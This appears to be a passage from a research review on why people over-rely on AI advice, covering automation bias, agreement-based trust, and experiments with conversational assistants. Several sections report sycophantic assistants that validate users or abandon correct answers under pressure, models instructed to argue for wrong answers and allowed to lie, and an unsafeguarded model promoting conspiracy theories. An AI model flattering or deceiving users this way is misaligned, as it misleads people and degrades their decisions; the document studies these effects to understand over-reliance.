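The result is still worrying for people who feel out of their depth. Suppose someone translating a contract into a language she barely knows is sure of only five phrases, and the translation program gets two of them wrong. Those five phrases are nearly all the evidence she has about the program, because she was mostly guessing at the rest and her agreement with it there is weak evidence. Lu and Yin suggest that such people may not be alarmed enough when the model contradicts answers they are confident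 in, and so may over-rely on it. A person who has felt unsure all along may have some reason to doubt the few answers she feels sure of, but she should then also admit that she has hardly any evidence that the model is good.

The four groups were meant to agree with the model equally often, but their averages ranged from 6.6 to 8.3 of the 12 dates, which complicates the comparison. Lu and Yin therefore analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with the model on at most 8 dates, which made the groups' agreement rates statistically indistinguishable.

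This may have introduced a bias, because agreement depended partly on which group people were in. The group with the highest average agreement probably lost the most members, and those who stayed had departed from the usual answers more than their peers. They may have been more independent-minded or just less attentive, and either could affect how much they relied on the model later. The effects were small enough for this selection to matter. The experiment gives reason to doubt that people weight agreement by confidence in the simple way the theory describes, but it is only tentative evidence of what they do instead.

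### When agreement raises confidence but not reliance

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) reports a rather different result. The study tested whether homophily, the tendency to favour people who resemble oneself, extends to algorithms that give answers similar to one's own. Participants read descriptions of real defendants from Pennsylvania and predicted whether each would be rearrested within three years.

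The researchers trained two models that were both about 66% accurate but disagreed on some defendants. The models disagreed on 10 of the first 15 cases. After a participant answered each of these 10, the computer chose which model's prediction to show, so that the advice matched the participant's own answers on 9, 5 or 1 of them. Some participants learned after each case whether the defendant had been rearrested, and the others did not. Everyone then judged 15 more defendants with advice from a single model and no feedback.

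Agreeing with the advice made people who had received no outcome feedback more confident in their own predictive ability. Those who had agreed on 5 of the 10 cases rated their ability 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had agreed on 1. Agreeing on 9 seemed to add another 0.17 points, but that difference was not statistically reliable. The researchers detected no effect among participants who had received feedback.

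Those gains in confidence were unwarranted. Participants were right on only 45% of the difficult cases, slightly worse than guessing, so the model's agreement with them was not evidence that it was accurate. They don't seem to have realised how badly they were doing, since they rated their confidence at 3.5 out of 5 on these cases, compared with 3.9 on the easy ones, where they were right 73% of the time.

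Yet in the main analysis, greater agreement had almost no effect on how much they later relied on the advice, as measured by the agreement fraction. In difficult cases, people without feedback relied on the advice more if they had agreed with it on 5 of the 10 earlier cases than if they had agreed on 1, but agreement on 9 did not increase reliance further. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who nearly always agreed with the advice may have found it redundant, while those who nearly always disagreed with it thought it was wrong.

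They offer two broader explanations for the weak results. People may not apply their social habits to machines, or they may do so only if they see a deeper similarity, such as shared values. The experiment also differed from Lu and Yin's in ways that could explain much of the gap:

- Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases that people felt sure about, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on difficult cases, where anyone who weights agreement by confidence should give it less weight.
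- Fogliato and colleagues told participants that the predictions came from a well-calibrated model and showed them its estimated probabilities, so participants had other reasons to rely on it.
- They excluded 369 of their 862 participants for failing attention checks and spread the remaining 493 over 18 conditions, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

The null result is therefore weak evidence against the agreement heuristic. The effect on confidence matters even if reliance stays the same, because a person who feels surer of a wrong answer has less reason to ask a colleague or recheck the file.

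In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) measured how agreement affected confidence case by case. They asked 81 people to choose one of three diagnoses for a patient described in a short text and to rate their confidence from 1 to 7. A synthetic voice then recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one, according to a script, and participants answered again. When the voice agreed, average confidence rose by 0.96 points. When it disagreed, participants changed their diagnosis 46% of the time, and average confidence in the final answer fell by only 0.09 points.

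The researchers interpret this lopsided pattern as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that supports what one already believes. The averages alone don't establish that, because confidence can change in this lopsided way without any bias. By Bayes' rule, the person in the earlier yes/no example who was 60% sure should become 78% sure if the model agrees with her. If it disagrees, she should switch answers and be 61% sure of the new one, so her confidence hardly changes.

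The participants who kept their diagnosis after a disagreement provide better evidence of bias. Their confidence fell by 0.36 points, much less than confidence rose after agreement. In the yes/no case, a person who is sure enough to keep her answer should lose more confidence after a disagreement than she would have gained after an agreement. The comparison is rough because the participants had three options and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, not as a probability.

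Röthlingshöfer and colleagues are most concerned about what they call "false confirmation", where the user and the system make the same mistake and the user is reassured. For example, a person who wrongly thinks their chest pain is indigestion may stay at home because a symptom checker agrees. Their experiment could not measure how often this happens because nobody scored the diagnoses for accuracy, but it suggests that hearing an automated voice agree is enough to make people noticeably more confident.

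### Assistants that tend to agree with their users

In the experiments with dates and defendants, people answered before they saw the prediction, and a model made each prediction without access to their answer. With conversational assistants, users often type their opinion before the assistant responds. These assistants also have a well-documented tendency to agree with users, flatter them or validate their views, which researchers call sycophancy, so some of the agreement only repeats the user's own opinion.

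As calculated earlier, a person who is right 70% of the time agrees on 62% of questions with an independent advisor that is right 80% of the time. Now suppose the advisor is an assistant that hears her answer first and simply adopts it half of the time. Its accuracy falls to 75%, while their agreement rises to 81%. If she judges it by agreement, she will think it has improved. It can also correct her only when they disagree, which now happens half as often.

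In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the separate question of whether this makes people trust sycophantic assistants more. They ran two experiments on personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in the place of someone whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

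People trusted the assistant more when it took their side. They rated its capability and reliability 6% higher in the first experiment and 8% higher in the second, and its moral integrity 6% and 9% higher. They also said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the sycophantic assistant as for the other one, so many seem to have mistaken its agreement for an independent opinion.

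The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment with 801 people. Agreement made participants more confident that they were in the right, whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI. The effect was larger among those who thought the advisor was more objective, as one would expect if people treat agreement as evidence, because agreement from an objective advisor would be stronger evidence.

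The difference in trust may partly reflect dislike of an unfair critic, because the sycophantic assistant was compared with one that found fault with the participant. In the live conversations, the critical assistant was instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Disputes between friends also rarely have answers that anyone can check, so the experiments show that agreement raises trust but not how often that trust is mistaken.

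Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included a more natural comparison. They tested four versions of the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the default version got no special instructions. A simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept wrong answers to a standard set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the share of questions each version ended up answering correctly.

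| Version | Right after repeated pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| Default | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

All four versions were about equally accurate on questions without pressure, so the instructions had changed how easily pressure altered the model's answers, not its underlying accuracy. Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one version. Trust ratings averaged 3.73 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the default. People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. Making the assistant more sycophantic than the default did not raise its ratings, perhaps because the default already agreed with users often.

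Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of tone, since people may have disliked how the accuracy-first version expressed its disagreement. The researchers also measured accuracy and trust on different tasks, so no participant had to choose between a correct answer and a pleasant one. Still, participants couldn't see that the version they trusted less was much better at sticking to a correct answer, and people who use such assistants at work usually can't either.

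These experiments leave open whether sycophancy makes people follow wrong advice. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Invisible Saboteurs*, using a task with known solutions. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty models, each with four planted errors. Every student used one chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and one that corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students were less likely to give up their misconceptions, followed unhelpful advice more often and repaired the models less well.

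The students relied on the two chatbots to a similar degree overall, so the damage came from the agreeable chatbot's responses and not from more frequent use. It didn't depend on a higher opinion of that chatbot either, since the students rated both as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. If they had been using agreement to judge the chatbots, they should have rated the agreeable one higher, though with only 24 students the study could have missed a modest difference. They may have over-relied on it simply because they accepted many of either chatbot's responses without judging their quality.

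## The view that people trust by default and check too little

The third view is that most over-reliance happens because people accept a machine's output without judging it. They assume the machine is right until something makes them doubt it, and they seldom look for reasons to doubt. If the students in that chatbot experiment did this, they had no faulty method of checking to fix. Researchers who studied aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms developed this view long before conversational assistants existed.

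### Errors in the cockpit

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong automated instruction, either without checking other information or despite having information that contradicts it. Researchers also use the term "complacency" for paying too little attention to a system because it usually works.

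Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilots who flew a simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message that an engine was on fire. Researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

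Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to watch a map and several gauges, and press the right button when the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them worked without automation. The other half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response, and the researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

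The aid was correct on 88 of 100 events, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6. The table shows the average number of events of each kind that the students handled correctly. Skitka reports the totals and most of the numbers that add up to them, and the 6.0 is calculated by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
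| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, users gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it got right and about 6 fewer on the others, so they did better overall. But they could have avoided those 6 errors by checking another part of the same screen. They followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of users followed all six.

They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Students who thought more of the instructions were wrong followed fewer of the wrong ones, but that may be because those who checked the gauges noticed the mistakes. The students who most often followed wrong instructions tended to agree that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks.

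The students may have seen the gauges and believed the aid instead. Skitka tested this by giving 200 other students written scenarios in which they had to choose between a computer's recommendation and gauges that contradicted it. The scenarios stated both readings and how reliable each source was. On average, these students showed no preference for the computer, and in the aircraft scenario they usually chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges.

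The evidence for this is indirect, since imagining an engine fire takes none of the attention that flying does. In two of the scenarios, people also leaned towards acting when one source recommended it and the other recommended doing nothing. The aid's wrong instructions in the simulator usually called for an action, so this preference may also explain why some students followed them.

In another simulator experiment with 144 students, pairs made about as many errors as people working alone, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no reliable effect.

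### When a check is worth the effort

Failing to check can be a sensible way to save time. Let *e* be the chance that the model is wrong and *d* the chance that a check would find and correct the mistake. Let *S* be how much more a right answer is worth to the person than a wrong one, and *c* the cost of checking in time and attention. If checking never leads her to reject a right answer, it is worthwhile when

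*e* × *d* × *S* > *c*.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this effort account with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one about 80% of the time. Participants first practised with the AI and saw the correct answers, then continued without any feedback. In one experiment, 114 people worked on large mazes, 50 squares across. A correct answer earned them 1 cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

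Suppose a check would correct 80% of the AI's mistakes. It is then worth 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 cent, or 0.16 cents, with the small bonus and 8 cents with the large one. The standard pay in these studies was $4 for 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second. Someone who values her time at that rate should spend at most 24 seconds on a check for the large bonus and half a second for the small one, which is too short for anyone to trace a path through a maze of that size.

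Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger, as the account predicts. Each person worked under both bonuses, so differences between people in skill or trust can't explain the result.

In another of the experiments, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. This is weaker evidence, because some of them may have tried to check and failed. People accepted far fewer wrong suggestions when mistakes were easier to see. One version of the display coloured the rest of the AI's suggested path blue after it went through a wall, and the 15 people who used this version accepted no wrong suggestions. The group was very small, but the result suggests that people do not follow a machine when they can see that it is wrong.

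These participants had seen the AI make mistakes in practice, so they had some idea of *e*. People who never get feedback have to guess it, and if they guess too low, they may never find out. Suppose an admissions reviewer thinks a model is wrong on 2% of files when it is wrong on 20%. She underestimates the value of checking by a factor of ten, so she doesn't check. She therefore finds no mistakes and keeps her estimate of 2%. With outcome feedback, she would learn about the model's mistakes whether or not she checked.

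*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) extends this reasoning to a simulated population of users. Checking is a separate action that takes extra effort, and collective over-reliance occurs when users stop checking and accept the AI's answers. Users also influence one another's choices, so a habit of not checking could spread. Because this is a simulation, it can show how such a habit might develop but not how often it does.

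The inequality also depends on whose gains and losses count. The reviewer spends her own time on a check, but a wrong rejection mostly harms the applicant. She may therefore reasonably skip a check that would be well worth it to the applicant.

### Deferring to a model known to be worse

More feedback would not solve all of these problems. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider someone who can either accept an AI's answer or spend effort *c* on working out her own. Call the AI's chance of being right *P*(AI) and hers *P*(H). Accepting gives her an expected gain of *P*(AI) × *S*, and working it out gives her *P*(H) × *S* − *c*. She does better to accept whenever

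*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *c*/*S*.

If a right answer earns her 6 pence and she would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort, *c*/*S* is about 0.17. She should accept the answers of an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than she is, even if she knows exactly how accurate both are. If a right answer earns her 60 pence, the margin falls to less than 2 points.

Holstein and colleagues then varied how much people earned for solving problems themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures with an AI's help. For each picture, participants could accept the AI's label or solve the picture themselves. One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they solved the picture themselves. A third also earned 3 pence, plus another 6 for solving pictures on which the AI had low confidence.

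| Payment | Accepted the AI's label directly | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same for any correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for solving any picture | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus for solving when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance but hardly changed accuracy. One reason is that some people chose to solve a picture to collect the bonus, then entered the AI's label anyway, so they gave the same answer but no longer counted as relying on the AI. People also accepted the AI's label less often on pictures where it was better than humans. The experiment shows that people respond to payment, but it doesn't isolate the effect of higher stakes, because the bonuses rewarded choosing to solve the picture as well as answering correctly.

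### Following advice when refusing is easy

Saving effort doesn't fully explain over-reliance if people follow bad advice even when refusing it is just as easy. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, which took no more effort than copying the AI.

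The study included five experiments with 3,132 people in total. When nothing depended on the answers, people without AI advice got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with access to it got 9.2% right. So the advice must have replaced some answers that people would have got right on their own.

Three of the experiments also tested what happened when people gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In two of these, participants had to request the advice. The stakes reduced the average number of requests, out of six questions, from 5.44 to 4.93 in one experiment and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the other. Accuracy rose from 10% to 17% and from 11% to 16% respectively, but people without AI still did much better, answering 33% and 27% of questions correctly.

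In the first of these experiments, people with AI access lost about 6 cents per question on average when money was at stake, compared with about 1 cent for people without it. They could have avoided any loss by declining every question. They answered because they thought they were probably right. Their average confidence was 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for people without AI.

This looks more like trust by default than a decision to save effort. The stakes had some effect, but people had little reason to look for mistakes they did not expect. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone checked the advice elsewhere, so it is unclear from the experiments how much the stakes increased checking. Ten cents is also a small sum, and the questions were unusual because the AI got nearly all of them wrong. People who follow it on such questions may be relying on a habit that works well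 on most others.

### Why people sometimes turn away from algorithms

Some well-known research seems to contradict this. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with payment tied to accuracy. One task was to predict how well applicants to a business school would do there. People who had seen the model's forecasts and their outcomes were less willing to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human forecaster who made similar mistakes.

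Over-reliance without feedback fits the idea of trust by default if people lose trust in a model when they see it fail. An admissions officer who never learns how the applicants fared never sees the model's mistakes. Missing feedback then prevents both excessive distrust of a good model and justified distrust of a bad one. Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld the right answers in the main part of their experiments partly because people react strongly when they see algorithms make mistakes.

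But people can also think they have seen a mistake when they haven't, like the overconfident user who blamed the model for every disagreement. They could then develop algorithm aversion without any outcome feedback, and agreement with the model would matter after all.

People also don't seem to start out with a general dislike of algorithms. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people made numerical estimates and then revised them after seeing advice. Laypeople gave the same advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

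People can prefer an algorithm to another person without deferring to it. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people in advice experiments typically move only about a third of the way towards an advisor's estimate. This tendency, called egocentric discounting, is a serious objection to the claim that people trust whatever advice they get.

Whether people answer before seeing the advice may explain part of the conflict. Most experiments on discounting are judge-advisor studies, in which people answer first, so keeping their answer takes no further effort. People in Skitka's simulator and the film quiz, like the Texas reviewers, could follow the advice without forming an opinion first. If that is the reason, the same person might discount advice in one setting and follow it too readily in the other. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

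### What this view predicts

If people trust by default, we would expect them to rely heavily on a model from the first case, before it has agreed with them on anything. If they then check only when it seems worth the effort, we would expect them to rely on it less when mistakes are more serious or checks are quicker. How often the model has agreed with them should matter much less than how serious mistakes are or how long checks take.

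Lu and Yin's experiment counts against a strong version of this view. Their three groups had the same incentives and did the same tasks, yet people relied more on the model when it had agreed with them more often. But participants had to give their own answers first, so they could not save effort by accepting a prediction without thinking. Agreement may matter mainly to people who have already formed an opinion, while effort and stakes affect whether they form one.

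The two views also imply different remedies. Someone who misjudges a model because it shares her mistakes needs independent evidence of its accuracy. Someone who never checks may need easier checks, higher stakes or a design that makes her think first. Telling her that the model is 90% accurate could give her another reason not to check. An experiment that varied both agreement and stakes could measure which has more influence. The experiments on mazes, pictures and films varied only incentives or effort, and Lu and Yin's first experiment varied only agreement.

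## Can people detect an unreliable assistant without being shown the answers?

Another way to compare the views is to keep agreement constant and vary how often the assistant is right. If people without feedback still rely less on the worse assistant, they must have noticed something other than agreement, such as weak arguments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind with conversational assistants.

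### Five conversations

The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at an American university. They first answered 30 questions with two options each and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that is speeding up. Another asked when a jar was half full if the sourdough starter in it doubled every day and filled the jar on day 10 (the answer is day 9). The researchers chose hard questions, and students in the first two experiments got 49% of them right, about the same as guessing.

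Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, spending up to five minutes on each question, and answered them again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. They told the students to expect "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

In four introductory conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the final conversation, it always argued against the student's original answer. In the first two experiments, this final advice was right about half the time in every group, so any difference in how often students followed it should reflect what they had learned from the first four conversations.

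For the introductory conversations, the researchers picked two questions that the student had answered confidently and correctly, and two that she had answered confidently but wrongly. An assistant that is always right agrees with her right answers and disputes her wrong ones, while an assistant that is always wrong does the reverse. Either way, she sees two agreements and two disagreements, all on answers she felt sure about. Unless somebody shows her the correct answers, she can't tell the assistants apart by counting agreements, even if she weights them by her confidence.

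### What happened without feedback

In Experiment 1, students saw the correct answer after each conversation. Experiment 2 used the same procedure but never showed students the answers. The table gives the share of students who switched to the assistant's answer in the final conversation.

| Assistant's record | Answers shown (123 students) | Answers not shown (128 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
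| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Feedback helped, but a 61% switching rate is high for an assistant that had just been wrong four times out of four. The rate was high partly because the final conversation was about a question the student had felt very unsure of. Jones and colleagues estimated that students would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

Students who got no feedback relied on the assistant just as much after four conversations in which it gave wrong answers as after four in which it gave correct ones. The researchers had expected them to notice some signs of unreliability, for instance when the assistant contradicted something they knew well.

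Experiment 2 is weak evidence because almost everyone switched, so the assistant's record could make little difference, and because the researchers ran it at a different time from Experiment 1. Experiment 3 addressed both problems. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to see the answers or not, and the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so every student who switched was over-relying on it.

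About half of the students received a one-line hint in place of each conversation. The hint came from "The LLM Assistant" and named the supposedly correct answer without giving a reason. The table shows how many students abandoned their right answer at the end.

| Format and record | Answers shown | Answers not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong before | 21% | 48% |
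| Hint, always right before | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, always wrong before | 6% | 16% |

In conversation, the assistant's record made a difference of 46 points when students got feedback. Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong did slightly better, but not significantly. With about 50 students in each group, a good record could still help a little without feedback, perhaps by as much as 10 points, but the results rule out an effect close to 46 points.

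Feedback also made one kind of over-reliance worse. Students who had seen that the assistant was right four times accepted a wrong answer from it 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students who had the same conversations but never saw the answers. The gap is too large to be chance. Trusting the assistant was reasonable given its record, but a good record doesn't guarantee that the next answer is right.

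Only 17% of students switched answers after a hint, which gave just the AI's recommendation, compared with 42% after a conversation. This is evidence against the simplest version of the view that people trust machines by default. If students accepted whatever an AI recommended, a hint should have worked about as well as a conversation. Having already committed to an answer probably made it easier for students to ignore a hint, but they had also committed to one before the conversations, so they switched mostly because of the argument.

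### Does trust only ever fall?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and "is lost rather than gained". The most direct evidence comes from Experiment 4, in which 263 adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The researchers told the human advisors which answer to argue for. Everyone saw the correct answer after each conversation. The advisors had been right in either all or half of the introductory conversations. The table shows how often people switched answers when the advisor disagreed with them.

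| Advisor | First conversation | Final, after a perfect record | Final, after a half-right record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 90% | 55% |
| Another person | 50% | 51% | 45% |

People readily followed GPT-5 in their first conversation, before it had a track record. A perfect record then added 7 points, which was not a significant increase, while being right only half the time made it far less persuasive.

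However, the comparison with the first conversation is not quite fair, because about 80% of the claims in those first conversations were true, compared with half in the final ones, and true claims are easier to argue for. When the researchers compared only conversations in which they had chosen at random whether the claim was true, a perfect record raised GPT-5's success from 74% to 90%. This difference was barely statistically significant, and another reasonable comparison did not reach significance. Together with the jump from 38% to 67% in Experiment 3, this suggests that people start out trusting these assistants a good deal and that confirmed successes can still raise their trust, which stays roughly where it began without confirmation.

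Human advisors gained almost nothing from a perfect record, perhaps because they often explained right answers badly. One said that the helium in a balloon makes it "defy gravity". When arguing for a true answer, human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. A listener who later learns that the answer was right may still have little respect for an advisor who defended it badly.

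GPT-5's advantage doesn't seem to come from people's respect for AI. Nobody told the participants whether their advisor was a person or an AI, and about half of those advised by a person thought it was an AI. They followed the advice about equally often whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human ones and contained far more mathematics.

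### What people did notice

Even without feedback, the assistant persuaded students more often when it was right. In the first conversations of Experiments 1 and 2, before anyone had seen an answer, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when its claim was true and 57% when it was false. In the first conversations of Experiment 3 without feedback, the rates were 65% and 59%, a difference that could easily be chance. But across first conversations with an AI in all four experiments, they were 82% and 60%, so the effect is probably real.

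People's ability to tell an assistant's true claims from its false ones depends heavily on how sure they are of their own answers. In a combined analysis of first and final conversations, true and false claims were about equally likely to persuade someone who was 50% confident in her original answer. At 90% confidence, true claims were about 17 percentage points more likely to persuade. Most of this difference came from people whose original answers were right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the assistant's estimated chance of persuading them fell from 82% to 60%, compared with a fall from 83% to 77% for people whose original answers were wrong.

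A likely reason is that some people who are confidently right know why they are right, so they can see where a bad argument fails. This would also explain why the advantage disappeared with one-line hints, which contain no argument to fault. In the introductory rounds of Experiment 3 without feedback, students switched after 25% of true hints and 32% of false ones. If this explanation is right, people who ask an assistant about something because they know little about it have little protection.

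True claims had an advantage partly because the assistants sometimes gave up their assigned position when it was false. They did so in 8% of those conversations, but in only one of the 1,467 where the position was true. Excluding all the conversations in which an assistant gave up reduces the overall lead of true claims from 10 points to 8, just short of statistical significance. The 8-point lead may understate the advantage, because the excluded conversations probably include some in which a student argued especially well.

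Students who resisted a false claim don't seem to have concluded that the assistant was unreliable. In the introductory rounds of Experiment 2, the assistant that was always right won 83% of its disagreements, and the one that was always wrong won 53%. Yet the two were equally persuasive in the final conversation.

Students' ratings did partly reflect the difference between the assistants. In Experiment 2, students rated on a seven-point scale how often the assistant had said something wrong. The average was 3.0 for the assistant that was always right and 4.0 for each of the others. In Experiment 3, the same rating showed no reliable difference among students who got no feedback, but those students did find the always-wrong assistant less persuasive and thought it more likely to have been instructed to mislead them.

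Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was bad. That caution would have been justified, since 45% of the answers students gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A student who blamed the assistant whenever she confidently disagreed with it would have misjudged a good assistant almost as often as she identified a bad one.

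Another possible explanation is that once a student accepts the assistant's answer, she no longer sees the case as one where it was wrong. If students also kept the answers that the assistant had supported, then by the end of each conversation in Experiment 2 they agreed with the always-wrong assistant on about 3 of the 4 introductory questions, and with the always-right one on about 3.7. Neither assistant would look bad to students who judged it by how often they agreed with it, which could explain why the ratings differed only modestly. The experiments did not test this explanation.

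### Why the studies of advisors came out differently

The result seems to conflict with the finding by Yaniv and Kleinberger and by Pescetelli and Yeung that people can recognise better advisors without feedback. Jones and colleagues point to several differences. Numerical advice can be obviously bad, such as dating the United States constitution to 1450, but with two options a wrong answer from an ignorant advisor looks the same as one from an expert who slipped. Pescetelli and Yeung's advisors could only recommend left or right, while an assistant can explain away an implausible answer. The equal numbers of agreements and disagreements also removed the cue that people in the earlier studies could have used.

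The balanced design may have mattered less than it seems, because the students knew so little about the questions. Their most confident answers were right about 55% of the time. On a random selection of such questions, they would have agreed with an assistant that was always right 55% of the time and with one that was always wrong 45% of the time. Nobody could detect that difference in four conversations. Someone who is right 70% of the time would agree with the two assistants on 70% and 30% of questions, and would soon notice a problem with the second. Participants in the dots task were about 70% accurate and had 100 trials with each advisor.

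So the experiments do not refute the optimistic view, which is only that people who do better than chance will succeed. They do show that being able to question an assistant does not adequately substitute for knowledge of the subject. False statements were a clue to wrong answers, since the AI advisors made them in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer and in only 7% of those in which they argued for a right one. But people would have needed to recognise the statements as false. People who reported more training in the relevant subject were no harder to persuade, although students who said they enjoy thinking hard were slightly harder, as we would expect from the effort account.

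The results also suggest that agreement was not the reason students relied so much on the assistant. Under Pescetelli and Yeung's rule, two confident agreements and two equally confident disagreements average out to a 50% chance that the assistant is right. A student who is 95% sure of her answer should not abandon it for advice with a 50% chance of being right, but in Experiment 3 between 38% and 48% of students did so after a conversation without feedback. They must have relied on the argument they were shown, or on a good opinion of AI assistants that they already had.

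That good opinion may have been reasonable. According to Jones and colleagues, the model could answer the questions correctly when it wasn't instructed to argue for a wrong answer. A student who knew she was right only half the time should normally defer to such a model, and she had no way of knowing that this one was unreliable. Many of the switches that count as over-reliance here might therefore have been sensible by the standard of Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker, who can use only the information she has.

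### When people know more and have money at stake

Jones and colleagues did not pay students for right answers, so some may not have thought hard. Payment might not have helped much, since it only modestly reduced reliance on bad advice in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found more hopeful results in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, where they paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions. In one group, 354 people discussed the questions with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

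People were right 70% of the time when working alone, 82% when Claude argued for the right answer, and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. The drop is larger than the gain, but people also had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If nobody moved away from Claude's position, it corrected about 41% of the mistakes people would have made and spoiled about 22% of the answers they would have got right, so true claims had an advantage here too.

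People also became less likely to accept wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or about 14 points over the whole quiz. Their acceptance of right answers did not fall reliably. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Liu and colleagues interpret this as people learning to discount Claude's arguments.

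General resistance to persuasion alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because people who had resisted a human persuader showed no such drop. The result conflicts with Jones and colleagues' only if people recognised the errors themselves rather than learning the answers some other way. Even then, both results could be right, because these participants did much better than chance on their own, had money at stake and saw more examples, all of which should make it easier to recognise a bad advisor.

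Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied people who were unsure and got results closer to those of Jones and colleagues. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. About 91% of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The two effects were not significantly different in size.

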